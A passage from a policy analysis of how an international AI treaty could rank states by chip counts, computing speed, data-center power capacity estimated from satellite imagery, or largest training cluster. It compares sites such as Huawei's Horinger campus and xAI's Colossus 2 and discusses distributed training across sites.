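Some such gaps come from what officials count. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, estimates AI computing by multiplying each year's shipments of AI servers by their average speed and adding up the last six years. This leaves out older machines, which the Western ledgers mostly still include. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) puts the country's total computing power, including ordinary servers, at 202 EFLOPS in 2021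 when counted by shipments and 140 when counted by facilities in use. The corresponding figures for 2023 were 435 and 230, according to CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025).

Rankings can also depend on the method. CAICT estimated that China had 45% of the world's AI computing in 2021 and the United States had 28%. In Epoch AI's data on GPU clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the total in May 2025 and China had 15%. Part of the difference is real, because American companies built a great deal of computing capacity between those dates, but the two organizations also counted different things.

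### Misreading the format

The table shows how a reader would misinterpret the official 1,590 EFLOPS by assuming the wrong number format. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the 4-bit row uses TPP.

| Assumed format | H100e |
|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.40 million |
| 8-bit | 0.80 million |
| 16-bit (the official format) | 1.61 million |
| 32-bit, in the H100's fast approximate mode | 3.2 million |
| 32-bit, in the H100's ordinary mode | 23.7 million |

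The last reading is easy to reject because Epoch AI counts only about 20 million H100e worldwide. The 8-bit reading is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. It gives nearly the same total that China had half a year earlier, so an analyst could mistake the error for slow growth. If the tier boundary were one million H100e, the error would move China into a lighter tier.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

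All these totals use peak speed, which a chip would reach only if its circuits were always busy. The circuits spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Meta reported using 38 to 43% of peak speed when training its Llama 3.1 405B model on H100s. The cloud company CoreWeave has reported more than 50% on chips of the same generation. Poorly tuned jobs may reach only 10 to 20%.

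Much less is known about Chinese chips. ChinaTalk considers the quality of Huawei's hardware and software an open question until someone tests it under ClusterMAX, an independent rating system for AI cloud services. The answer could undo the reversal between the H20 and the Ascend 910C. If the H20s ran at 40% of their peak speed, the 910Cs would provide the same total speed at about 18% of theirs, which would be poor performance but is possible.

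The treaty body would do better to assign states to tiers by peak speed than by achieved speed. Peak speed is a property of the chip and stays the same whoever owns it. Achieved speed depends on the job and the programmers' skill, so a state could move up a tier by improving its software. A state that wanted a lighter tier would also have a reason to run its tests badly on purpose, and inspectors would struggle to prove that it had. Achieved speed is closer to what a developer can do with the hardware, which makes it more useful for other questions, such as how long a forbidden training run would take.

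Idle chips, like stored ones, should count in full, and there may be many of them. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025) finds that use varies widely across China's AI computing centers, especially those that local governments built. The ministry publishes a utilization rate, which was 71.4% in June 2026 according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026), but that rate measures how full the server racks are, not how heavily the chips are used.

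### One conversion table for all members

A treaty could avoid most of the trouble with formats by not requiring states to report their computing speed. An annex would list every accelerator model with a fixed score in H100e. Each state would declare how many chips of each model it has, and the treaty body would multiply those counts by the scores. China's jump from 90 to 748 EFLOPS could not have happened under this system, because the government would have had no format to change.

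Someone would have to keep the table up to date, since designers release new chips every year. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex and lets the treaty's institutions revise its limits over time. A technical committee could similarly score new chips, but the United States and China design most of them and would both want seats on it. Each would know which scores raised its rival's total. For example, raising the Ascend 910C's score from 0.77 to 0.85 would add about 52,000 H100e to China's total, even if China had no new chips.

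The committee could build on existing tests. ITU's *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark* describes a method for benchmarking AI processors that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, published in 2020. The agency's benchmarking work also covers AI clusters. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but under a treaty some would want low ones, and a test that relies on the manufacturer to tune its own software would then give too low a score. It would be safer to calculate the score from the chip's circuits and use benchmarks only as a check. Until the committee had scored a new chip, it could give that chip the score of the fastest one on the list, so that designers had a reason to submit their specifications quickly.

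Companies can also design chips to fit a rule, as Nvidia has done openly and legally. The American export controls of October 2022 restricted chips by arithmetic speed and by the bandwidth of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had less bandwidth but kept most of the speed. When the United States tightened the speed limit a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but unusually fast memory, making it good at inference. A treaty that scored chips only by arithmetic speed would encourage more designs like the H20.

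Adding memory bandwidth to the score would reduce that incentive, but negotiators would have to agree on how to weigh bandwidth against speed, and the right weighting depends on the job. Chip designs are also becoming less alike. Some new accelerators keep their working memory on the processor, and others perform larger mathematical steps, so equal rated speeds are a less reliable sign of equal performance than they were when nearly everyone used similar GPUs. I think a single table is still workable, but only with regular revisions and some tolerance for chips it scores inaccurately.

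### Total speed against the three tests

When a state buys well-known chip models from foreign companies, outsiders can estimate total speed about as well as they can count chips. Their estimates are worse for domestic chips. ChinaTalk attributes the wide range of its estimate for domestic chips mainly to uncertainty about the conversion factors, especially Huawei's, and less to uncertainty about the number of chips. But governments often publish total speeds, which analysts can compare with their own estimates.

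A total with no breakdown is easy to misreport and almost impossible to audit. Even the Chinese government would have to estimate part of its own total, because its monitoring platform had connected only about 72% of declared capacity by the end of March 2026. A declaration that lists chips by model and site is much better, because inspectors can compare it with a registry and visit a sample of the sites.

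Total speed follows frontier capability more closely than a chip count does, because it gives newer, faster accelerators more weight. However, a country can reach a high total with many small computing centers. CAICT considers a high-end cluster of about ten thousand chips necessary for training a large foundation model, whereas much smaller centers are enough for inference and for adapting existing models. In June 2026 China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each, but its total of 2,185 EFLOPS also includes smaller facilities, and the ministry has not published how much each group contributes.

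## Data-center power capacity

Nearly all the electricity that AI chips use turns into heat, which the operator must remove from the building. At a large site this takes rows of fans and cooling towers that satellites can photograph. Outsiders can therefore estimate a site's power capacity without sales records or the owner's help. A treaty would state this capacity in megawatts of IT power.

### From cooling equipment to megawatts

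Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group compiles its public database of AI data centers. Analysts start from company announcements, news reports and social media, which often name only a city or county, and then search satellite images of the area. They look for cooling units on or around a building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Together, these features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. For example, after reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county for cleared land and found buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

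Next, the analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. Epoch AI has worked out from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products how these features relate to the heat a unit can remove. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information.

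At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. This match confirms only the towers' rating. Epoch AI attributes 79 MW of IT power to each building at the site, so much of the cooling capacity may be spare.

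Specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it, for instance how fast the fans turn. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, such as those based on a known number of chips. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW would then have an 80% chance of having between 71 and 140 MW.

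Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. It caught the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error could easily have gone unnoticed. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside and can each hold tens of thousands of chips. Cooling designs also differ by region. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a campus with no central chiller plant, a design common in that region but rare in the United States.

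### Permits and grid records

Documents can narrow the estimate. In the United States, data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the permits give the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough backup for the site's peak load, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures for total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

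Utility records can be more precise than images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines Colossus 1, an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the locations and capacities of two substations there, one of 8 MW and one of 150 MW. Satellite images showed a third substation about as large as the 150 MW one, suggesting another 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed. The published total was 300 MW, whereas Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW.

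Permits record what a company may build, which can differ from what it has built. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the owner of Colossus 1 had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025.

Company announcements can be too optimistic. Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its planned 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and later images suggest that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The company first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 but later gave December 2026 for the initial phase, so a government that relied on the original schedule would have declared 100 MW of capacity that did not yet exist.

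A treaty would also have to distinguish capacity from consumption. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 would therefore draw between 72 and 112 MW on average. Two states with identical sites could truthfully report different figures if one reported its meter readings and the other its IT power.

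### Huawei's Horinger campus

Many countries do not publish permits online, so analysts there depend more on images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used images to estimate the power and computing speed of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it has far fewer cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling model gave a total of 286 MW of IT power for these four buildings.

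Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists only 170 MW as operating. Two adjustments account for the difference:

| Step | IT power |
|---|---|
| Capacity of the four buildings, from their cooling equipment | 286 MW |
| After assuming that about 76% of the racks are occupied | 216 MW |
| After subtracting Building 2, which has not opened (46 MW) | 170 MW |

The 76% occupancy rate is the reported figure for the whole Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, and Huawei's own rate may be quite different. If every rack in the three open buildings were full, they would hold about 224 MW of servers instead of 170 MW.

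The evidence that these buildings are running is indirect but fairly good. One image shows what looks like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts", which appear around moving objects because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Cars were parked outside one building. Building 2 showed no such signs, and a local government notice implies that it was complete but not yet operating in September 2026. Epoch AI expects it to open in December.

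The images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had equipped each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or roughly 1,500 watts of IT power per chip, including its share of the server and other equipment. At about 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs provide nearly all of the estimated 81,000 H100e, which has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If the racks were full, the central estimate would be about 107,000 H100e.

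Cottier and Bye checked their estimate against Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and the estimate implies that about 11% of the available stock would be at Horinger by August. That share is plausible, but the comparison is not an independent test, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales data to decide which chips to expect there. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a data center, and that objection still applies to the Horinger estimate.

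The date of a measurement can matter as much as its method. According to Epoch AI's timeline, the campus had 87 MW and 41,000 H100e until Building 5 opened in August 2026 and roughly doubled both. If China had declared its capacity each July, the 2026 declaration would have been out of date within weeks.

### The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye compare Horinger with the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which xAI started and SpaceX now owns. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* relies less on inference, because a SpaceX securities filing gives the number of chips and their power. Estimates of IT power based on the cooling equipment (about 850 MW) and the gas turbines (about 900 MW) were reasonably close to the 946 MW that Epoch AI derived from the filing.

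| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 113,000 | 440,000 | 3.9 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Computing speed | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 13.7 |

Colossus 2 has about four times as many chips as Horinger, nearly six times the power and about 14 times the computing speed. Each of its Nvidia chips uses about 40% more power than a Huawei chip, including the rest of the server, but is more than three times as fast. A Huawei data center as efficient as Horinger would need about 2,300 MW to match Colossus 2's speed.

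Colossus 2 is far ahead of Horinger, even allowing for uncertainty in Horinger's figure. At the top of the 90% interval, Horinger would have only 13% of Colossus 2's computing speed. The gap has also widened. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, about 18 times Horinger's speed.

### How much computing a megawatt provides

Computing capacity per megawatt varies even among large, recent sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt, compared with about 480 at Horinger. The next table adds figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and general list of sites.

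| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | Huawei | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| New Carlisle, US | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 1, US | Nvidia | 340 MW | 276,000 | 810 |
| Google Omaha, US | Google | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2, US | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
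| Stargate Abilene, US | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

Sites can rank differently by power than by computing speed. New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing speed. The table also reflects Epoch AI's assumptions. Epoch AI thinks both Chinese sites run almost entirely on Ascend 910Cs, so most of the difference between their rates probably comes from how it modeled the servers.

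Newer chips do more with the same electricity. Omaha shows this clearly because Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to every building there:

| Omaha building | Opening | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

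Between Buildings 1 and 3, computing speed per megawatt grew about 1.6-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the same rate for chip performance per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing speed every seven, which implies slightly slower growth in computing speed per megawatt, about 1.4-fold a year.

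These conversions are unstable. In June 2026 Epoch AI put the first two Omaha buildings at 65,000 H100e, but its September figure for the same buildings is 88,000. The estimate could have risen by a third without any change at the site.

A tier boundary in megawatts would therefore become more lenient every year. A 100 MW data center could run about 48,000 H100e at Horinger's efficiency, 118,000 at Colossus 2's and 510,000 at the efficiency projected for Omaha's fifth building. If efficiency kept growing 1.6-fold a year, negotiators would have to lower the boundary from 100 MW to under 10 MW within five years to keep it at the same amount of computing. Satellites would have trouble finding sites that small.

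### What outsiders can find

Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power when it opened in November 2025. Its coverage grew to an estimated 44%, at 86 sites, by September 2026 and 46% by early December. The December estimate has a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

Some data centers may be missing because they fall outside the database's focus, not because they are secret. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have roughly 100 MW or more when finished, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Most of the sites are American. Coverage in a particular country could therefore be much lower than 46%, and a treaty body would need a nearly complete list for each state close to a tier boundary.

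How small a site can be before satellites miss it depends mainly on its cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| IT power | Approximate number of H100s | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on so small a building |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a container |

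The limit of about 10 MW for reliable detection comes from a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the results would fit a limit of 4 MW equally well. The test also used only sites that nobody was trying to hide. The Federation of American Scientists says satellite images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one.

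The same limit in megawatts also allows more computing as chips become more efficient. Ten megawatts supports about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's rate and 12,000 at Colossus 2's, but would support about 51,000 at the rate projected for Omaha in mid-2028. Unless detection improves, the largest site that satellites might miss will have more computing capacity with each generation of chips.

Electricity records can help identify AI data centers, but other users also draw large amounts of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. That is nearly two-thirds of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 AI sites in Epoch AI's database. Aluminum smelters, chip factories and paper mills have similarly steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers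 above 10 MW worldwide, many of which do little or no AI work. A site with its own power plant may not appear in utility records.

Satellite images and electricity data can produce a list of candidate sites, but inspectors may still have to look inside them. Scher and colleagues propose in-person inspections wherever power use is anomalously high, and Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to work best when combined with visits to suspect sites. The treaty would have to give inspectors the right to visit such sites in states of every tier, since otherwise a state's placement could depend on sites they were not allowed to check.

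### National totals

Estimates for whole countries are much less certain than estimates for single sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published figures for China's data-center capacity differ 15-fold. Their building-by-building count gives China more than 24 GW and the United States 56 GW by the end of 2026.

Both totals include ordinary data centers, so comparing them understates the American lead in AI. The United States has about 2.3 times as much data-center power capacity as China, but it had about five times as much AI computing in Epoch AI's 2025 data on GPU clusters. China's official computing total for June 2026, about 2.2 million H100e, would need 4.6 GW at Horinger's rate of power per H100e. The real power need is probably somewhat higher because many of the chips are older, but most of China's 24 GW must be used for other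 work or unused.

Everlyn and colleagues describe high data-center vacancy in China alongside a shortage of AI capacity. China has few problems supplying electricity to data centers, but export controls limit its supply of chips. A treaty that used power capacity as its metric would therefore place China higher than its AI hardware alone would justify.

Negotiators could count only AI data centers, but they would then need a rule for classifying buildings. Horinger's North zone was easy to exclude because it had so little cooling. A building with both AI and ordinary servers would be harder to classify, and its owner could change the mix without changing the exterior. The treaty would also have to specify whether empty racks count. Once all four of Horinger's buildings are open, its capacity would be 286 MW with empty racks and 216 MW without them. Counting the full capacity would be safer,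 because inspectors can check it from outside and an operator can fill an empty rack quickly.

### Power capacity against the three tests

Power capacity is the easiest metric to measure from outside, at least for large sites. Outsiders can usually estimate it to within a factor of 1.4 without the owner's permission, which is better than they can do for a chip count when the owner's purchases are secret. Errors at different sites partly cancel in a national total, but missing sites and mistakes that affect many sites at once, such as a wrong assumption about a common cooling design, do not cancel.

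Power capacity is also fairly hard to misreport for sites that outsiders know about. A state that declared 50 MW for a campus with 286 MW of cooling would have to explain the difference. Overstatement is a greater risk than it looks, because images can reveal that a building is unfinished but not that it is empty inside. A government that wanted to appear powerful could point to real halls with working cooling but few chips.

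A state's data-center power capacity is weak evidence that it can train a frontier model, but a low figure is useful for ruling that out. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports an analysis by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, which found that the power needed to train a leading model has more than doubled every year for a decade. By 2030 a single training run could need more than 4 GW. A state with little data-center power therefore cannot train such a model at home, whatever chips it buys. For example, a state with 50 MW of data-center power, all of it supplying chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, could run at most about 59,000 H100e, roughly a twentieth of that one site's total.

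A high total is much less informative, for the same reasons as a high total speed. Even one campus's power is a rough guide to the size of a training cluster, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as a single site whether or not a network connects them. The treaty body could still use power to clear small states quickly, by multiplying their megawatts by the best conversion rate available at the time, but it would need other evidence before moving a state into the top tier.

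## The largest single cluster

National totals of chips, speed or megawatts don't show how the hardware is arranged. The combined speed of the largest single cluster adds that information. For years it was a good sign of frontier training, because developers had to put their chips in one place to train a leading model. According to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building. But Llama 4 used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, and Microsoft has since linked campuses in different US states.

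### Why the chips had to be close together

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how to change the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its performance. Researchers call these proposed changes gradients. When many chips share the job, each processes part of the batch, and all of them must combine their gradients before the next step. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer at the company, explains that one slow connection therefore leaves the other chips idle until it catches up.

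The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so one set of its 32-bit gradients takes up about 2.7 terabytes. Its training took about 235,000 steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that exchanging the gradients at every step over home internet connections of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

Splitting the batch is the least demanding way to share the work, but developers also split the model itself. Chips that share the calculations of a single layer have to exchange results constantly, while chips that hold successive layers pass results on less often. Meta keeps the first kind of traffic within one zone of a building and the second within one building. Only gradients and updated parameters travel between buildings, and they make up about 11% of all traffic.

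Microsoft's Fairwater data centers have a similar hierarchy. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), chips in the same 72-chip rack exchange data at 1.8 terabytes (14,400 gigabits) per second, while chips in different racks do so at 800 gigabits per second.

Distance also adds a delay that extra cables cannot remove. A signal in optical fiber needs about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. In practice, NVIDIA finds that the delay between regions is often 20 milliseconds or more.

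### Two definitions of a cluster

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed legal definition. Its "covered chip cluster" is a group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that sixteen H100s have. The chips belong to one group if any of these conditions holds:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbps.
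- They are networked to work on a job together.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbps because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary owners would not break the rule by accident. They added the memory limit to prevent illicit training across several small groups of chips. The version of the draft on If Anyone Builds It has no memory limit, which makes a large difference for chips like the H20, which has more memory than an H100 but only about 15% of its computing speed. Fewer than sixteen H20s would exceed the memory limit, but more than a hundred would be needed to exceed the computing limit.

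This definition determines which hardware the inspectors monitor, so it only has to give a yes or a no. To use it to assign states to tiers, the treaty body would have to find the largest group of hardware in each state and add up the speed of the hardware in it.

Epoch AI's simpler 10 km rule of thumb counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not they are networked. The table applies both definitions to Microsoft's linked campuses and to the earlier example of a state with 200,000 chips spread over a hundred sites, assuming those chips are H100s. Epoch AI lists Fairwater Atlanta at 769,000 H100e and put Fairwater Wisconsin at 446,000 in mid-2026.

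| Hardware | Largest cluster by Epoch AI's rule | Largest cluster by the draft's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta alone | 769,000 H100e | 769,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta and Wisconsin, linked | 769,000 H100e | 1,215,000 H100e |
| 100 distant sites of 2,000 H100e, without fast links | 2,000 H100e | 2,000 H100e |
| The same 100 sites, networked for one job | 2,000 H100e | 200,000 H100e |

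Both definitions give the same result for a single campus, but they can overstate the cluster's size. If several tenants ran separate networks in one operator's neighboring halls, either definition would still add their chips together.

For the linked campuses, the draft's definition gives a total 58% higher than Epoch AI's. The draft's definition would also include more than these two campuses, because the same Microsoft network connects older supercomputers and the company's other data centers around the world, and 25 Gbps is very little for a link between large data centers. Read literally, the bandwidth condition could merge a cloud company's sites in many countries into one cluster, and the metric would then differ little from total computing speed. Epoch AI's rule has the opposite fault, because it counts two campuses 50 km apart as separate no matter how fast the link between them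 is.

In the last two rows, the draft's result changes a hundredfold even though no chips move. The result depends on whether the sites are working together, which outsiders usually cannot see. Drafters could raise the bandwidth limit to avoid merging ordinary data centers, but the bandwidth needed for training varies widely with model size and method.

### Links between large company sites

Power is the main reason for spreading a training job over several sites. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that power and cooling limits are driving the largest clusters beyond single data centers.

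Meta's links between buildings can carry only an eighth to a third of the traffic that the machines inside could send. Li and colleagues still report high GPU use in jobs with 100,000 GPUs. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*.

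Microsoft opened its Atlanta campus in October 2025 and connected it to its Wisconsin campus by dedicated fiber. A Microsoft executive quoted in *multicluster training* puts the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second. If all of that capacity were available between the two campuses, sending a set of 16-bit gradients for a two-trillion-parameter model would take about 0.08 seconds.

Smaller companies are building such links too. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system from the cloud company WhiteFiber that connects data centers over 83 km of fiber at 136 terabits per second, forming what it calls a single logical supercluster.

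How much speed a developer loses depends heavily on its engineering. Li and colleagues ran small tests with 64 and 128 H100s. The link between two groups of chips had a sixteenth of the capacity needed to carry all their traffic. With a conventional 17-billion-parameter model, training was 28% faster when gradients crossed the link than when results passing between layers did. With a 40-billion-parameter "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, training was 49% faster when the results between layers crossed the link instead. An analyst who knew only the length and capacity of a cable therefore couldn't say how well two sites would train together.

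### Methods that need little communication

Other methods reduce the need for fast links. In one called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before exchanging the accumulated changes with the others. This cuts communication up to 500-fold with a small loss in quality.

Google DeepMind developed the idea further in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing connections between data centers can provide. In simulations with eight data centers, the new method required 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, while the standard method required 198 Gbps. Real models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for the standard method.

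Looser links can even be an advantage, because a broken chip stops only its own group. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a system of 2.4 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so that one breaks down every 13 seconds. The simulated system spent 40% of its time on useful work when organized as one tightly connected group, and 86% when organized as sixteen loosely connected groups. The paper's physical experiments used only thousands of chips, so nobody has yet shown publicly that the method works at the scale of a frontier run.

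The loss in quality grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites measurements in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates to a factor of six at 10,000 sites. This may be consistent with Google DeepMind's small drop in scores, because a developer can need a lot of extra compute to gain a fraction of a percentage point.

Volunteers and small companies have also trained models over the ordinary internet. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, spent 16% of its training run on communication, with about 7 minutes of it after every 38 minutes of training. At the end of 2025, the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubts that these groups can gather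 enough chips to catch up this decade. That obstacle would matter much less to a government that already had hundreds of thousands of accelerators in its territory.

Frontier training is also becoming easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the scores. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference and need few exchanges between sites. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, combining the output of more than 800 machines and using about four times as much compute for the attempts as for updating the model.

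### What a state would lose by splitting its chips

If splitting a cluster were expensive, a cluster limit would largely enforce itself. Epoch AI estimated the cost with a plan for a training run using 10 gigawatts, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. A ring of fiber 4,800 km long would connect the sites, and the model would have 72 trillion parameters. Each step would take about 5 seconds to compute. The exchange of gradients would take:

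72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 0.024 seconds of delay ≈ 0.22 seconds

Even if no computing took place during the exchange, training would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

The 5% figure depends on very large batches. Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of text) per batch, extrapolating from smaller experiments, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was trained with at most 63 million. With 63 million tokens per batch, a step would take only about 0.27 seconds, so the same exchange could lengthen training by 80%. The operator could reduce this delay by overlapping the exchange with the computing or by installing more fiber.

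The cost estimate may also be low. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft alone has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. Those deals are worth about 25 times Epoch AI's figure, though they may serve much more than one training job.

Suppose a state planned a campus of 400,000 H100e but instead built eight distant campuses of 50,000. By Epoch AI's rule for what counts as one site, its largest cluster would be 88% smaller. Its ability to train a large model would fall much less:

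| Connection between the eight campuses | Equivalent single campus |
|---|---|
| Dedicated fiber, with a 5% loss of time | 380,000 H100e |
| Slow links, with 1.5 times less effective compute | 267,000 H100e |

These figures are rough because they apply results from particular designs to any state. But the loss would have to be far greater for the metric to fall as much as capability does.

Transformer reaches a different conclusion by looking at what companies do. They keep building giant campuses even though it is hard to find enough power for them, which suggests that splitting training across sites is still much less efficient. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get them. With several sites, long links can fail, the software is more complicated, and a company needs permits in each place. A future training method might also need faster communication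 than distant sites can provide.

However, these preferences formed without a treaty. A cluster limit would add a reason to split compute across sites, especially for a government that wanted to keep foreign inspectors out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that large training runs will probably stay in a few big data centers while they are legal, but that covert runs under a ban would probably be widely distributed. It considers even sites of about 5,000 chips potentially relevant, and recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding data centers.

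A treaty body couldn't treat a scattered layout as a sign of bad faith, because smaller sites can use spare capacity at existing power plants and often get grid connections sooner. In the United States, grid connection requests for 200 MW or more take more than 55 months to process.

### States that would rank too low or too high

Ranking states by their largest single cluster can place a large AI power like China too low. China's official total is about 2.2 million H100e, but the VNET campus in Bayin Ulanqab, one of the largest Epoch AI has documented in the country, has only about 123,000.

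The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, has 473 MW, making it the world's fifth-largest AI data center by power in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking. Even at the low efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, it would have about 227,000 H100e. Unless China has a much larger campus that Epoch AI has missed, Malaysia would rank above China by largest single site, although China develops leading models and has far more total computing power.

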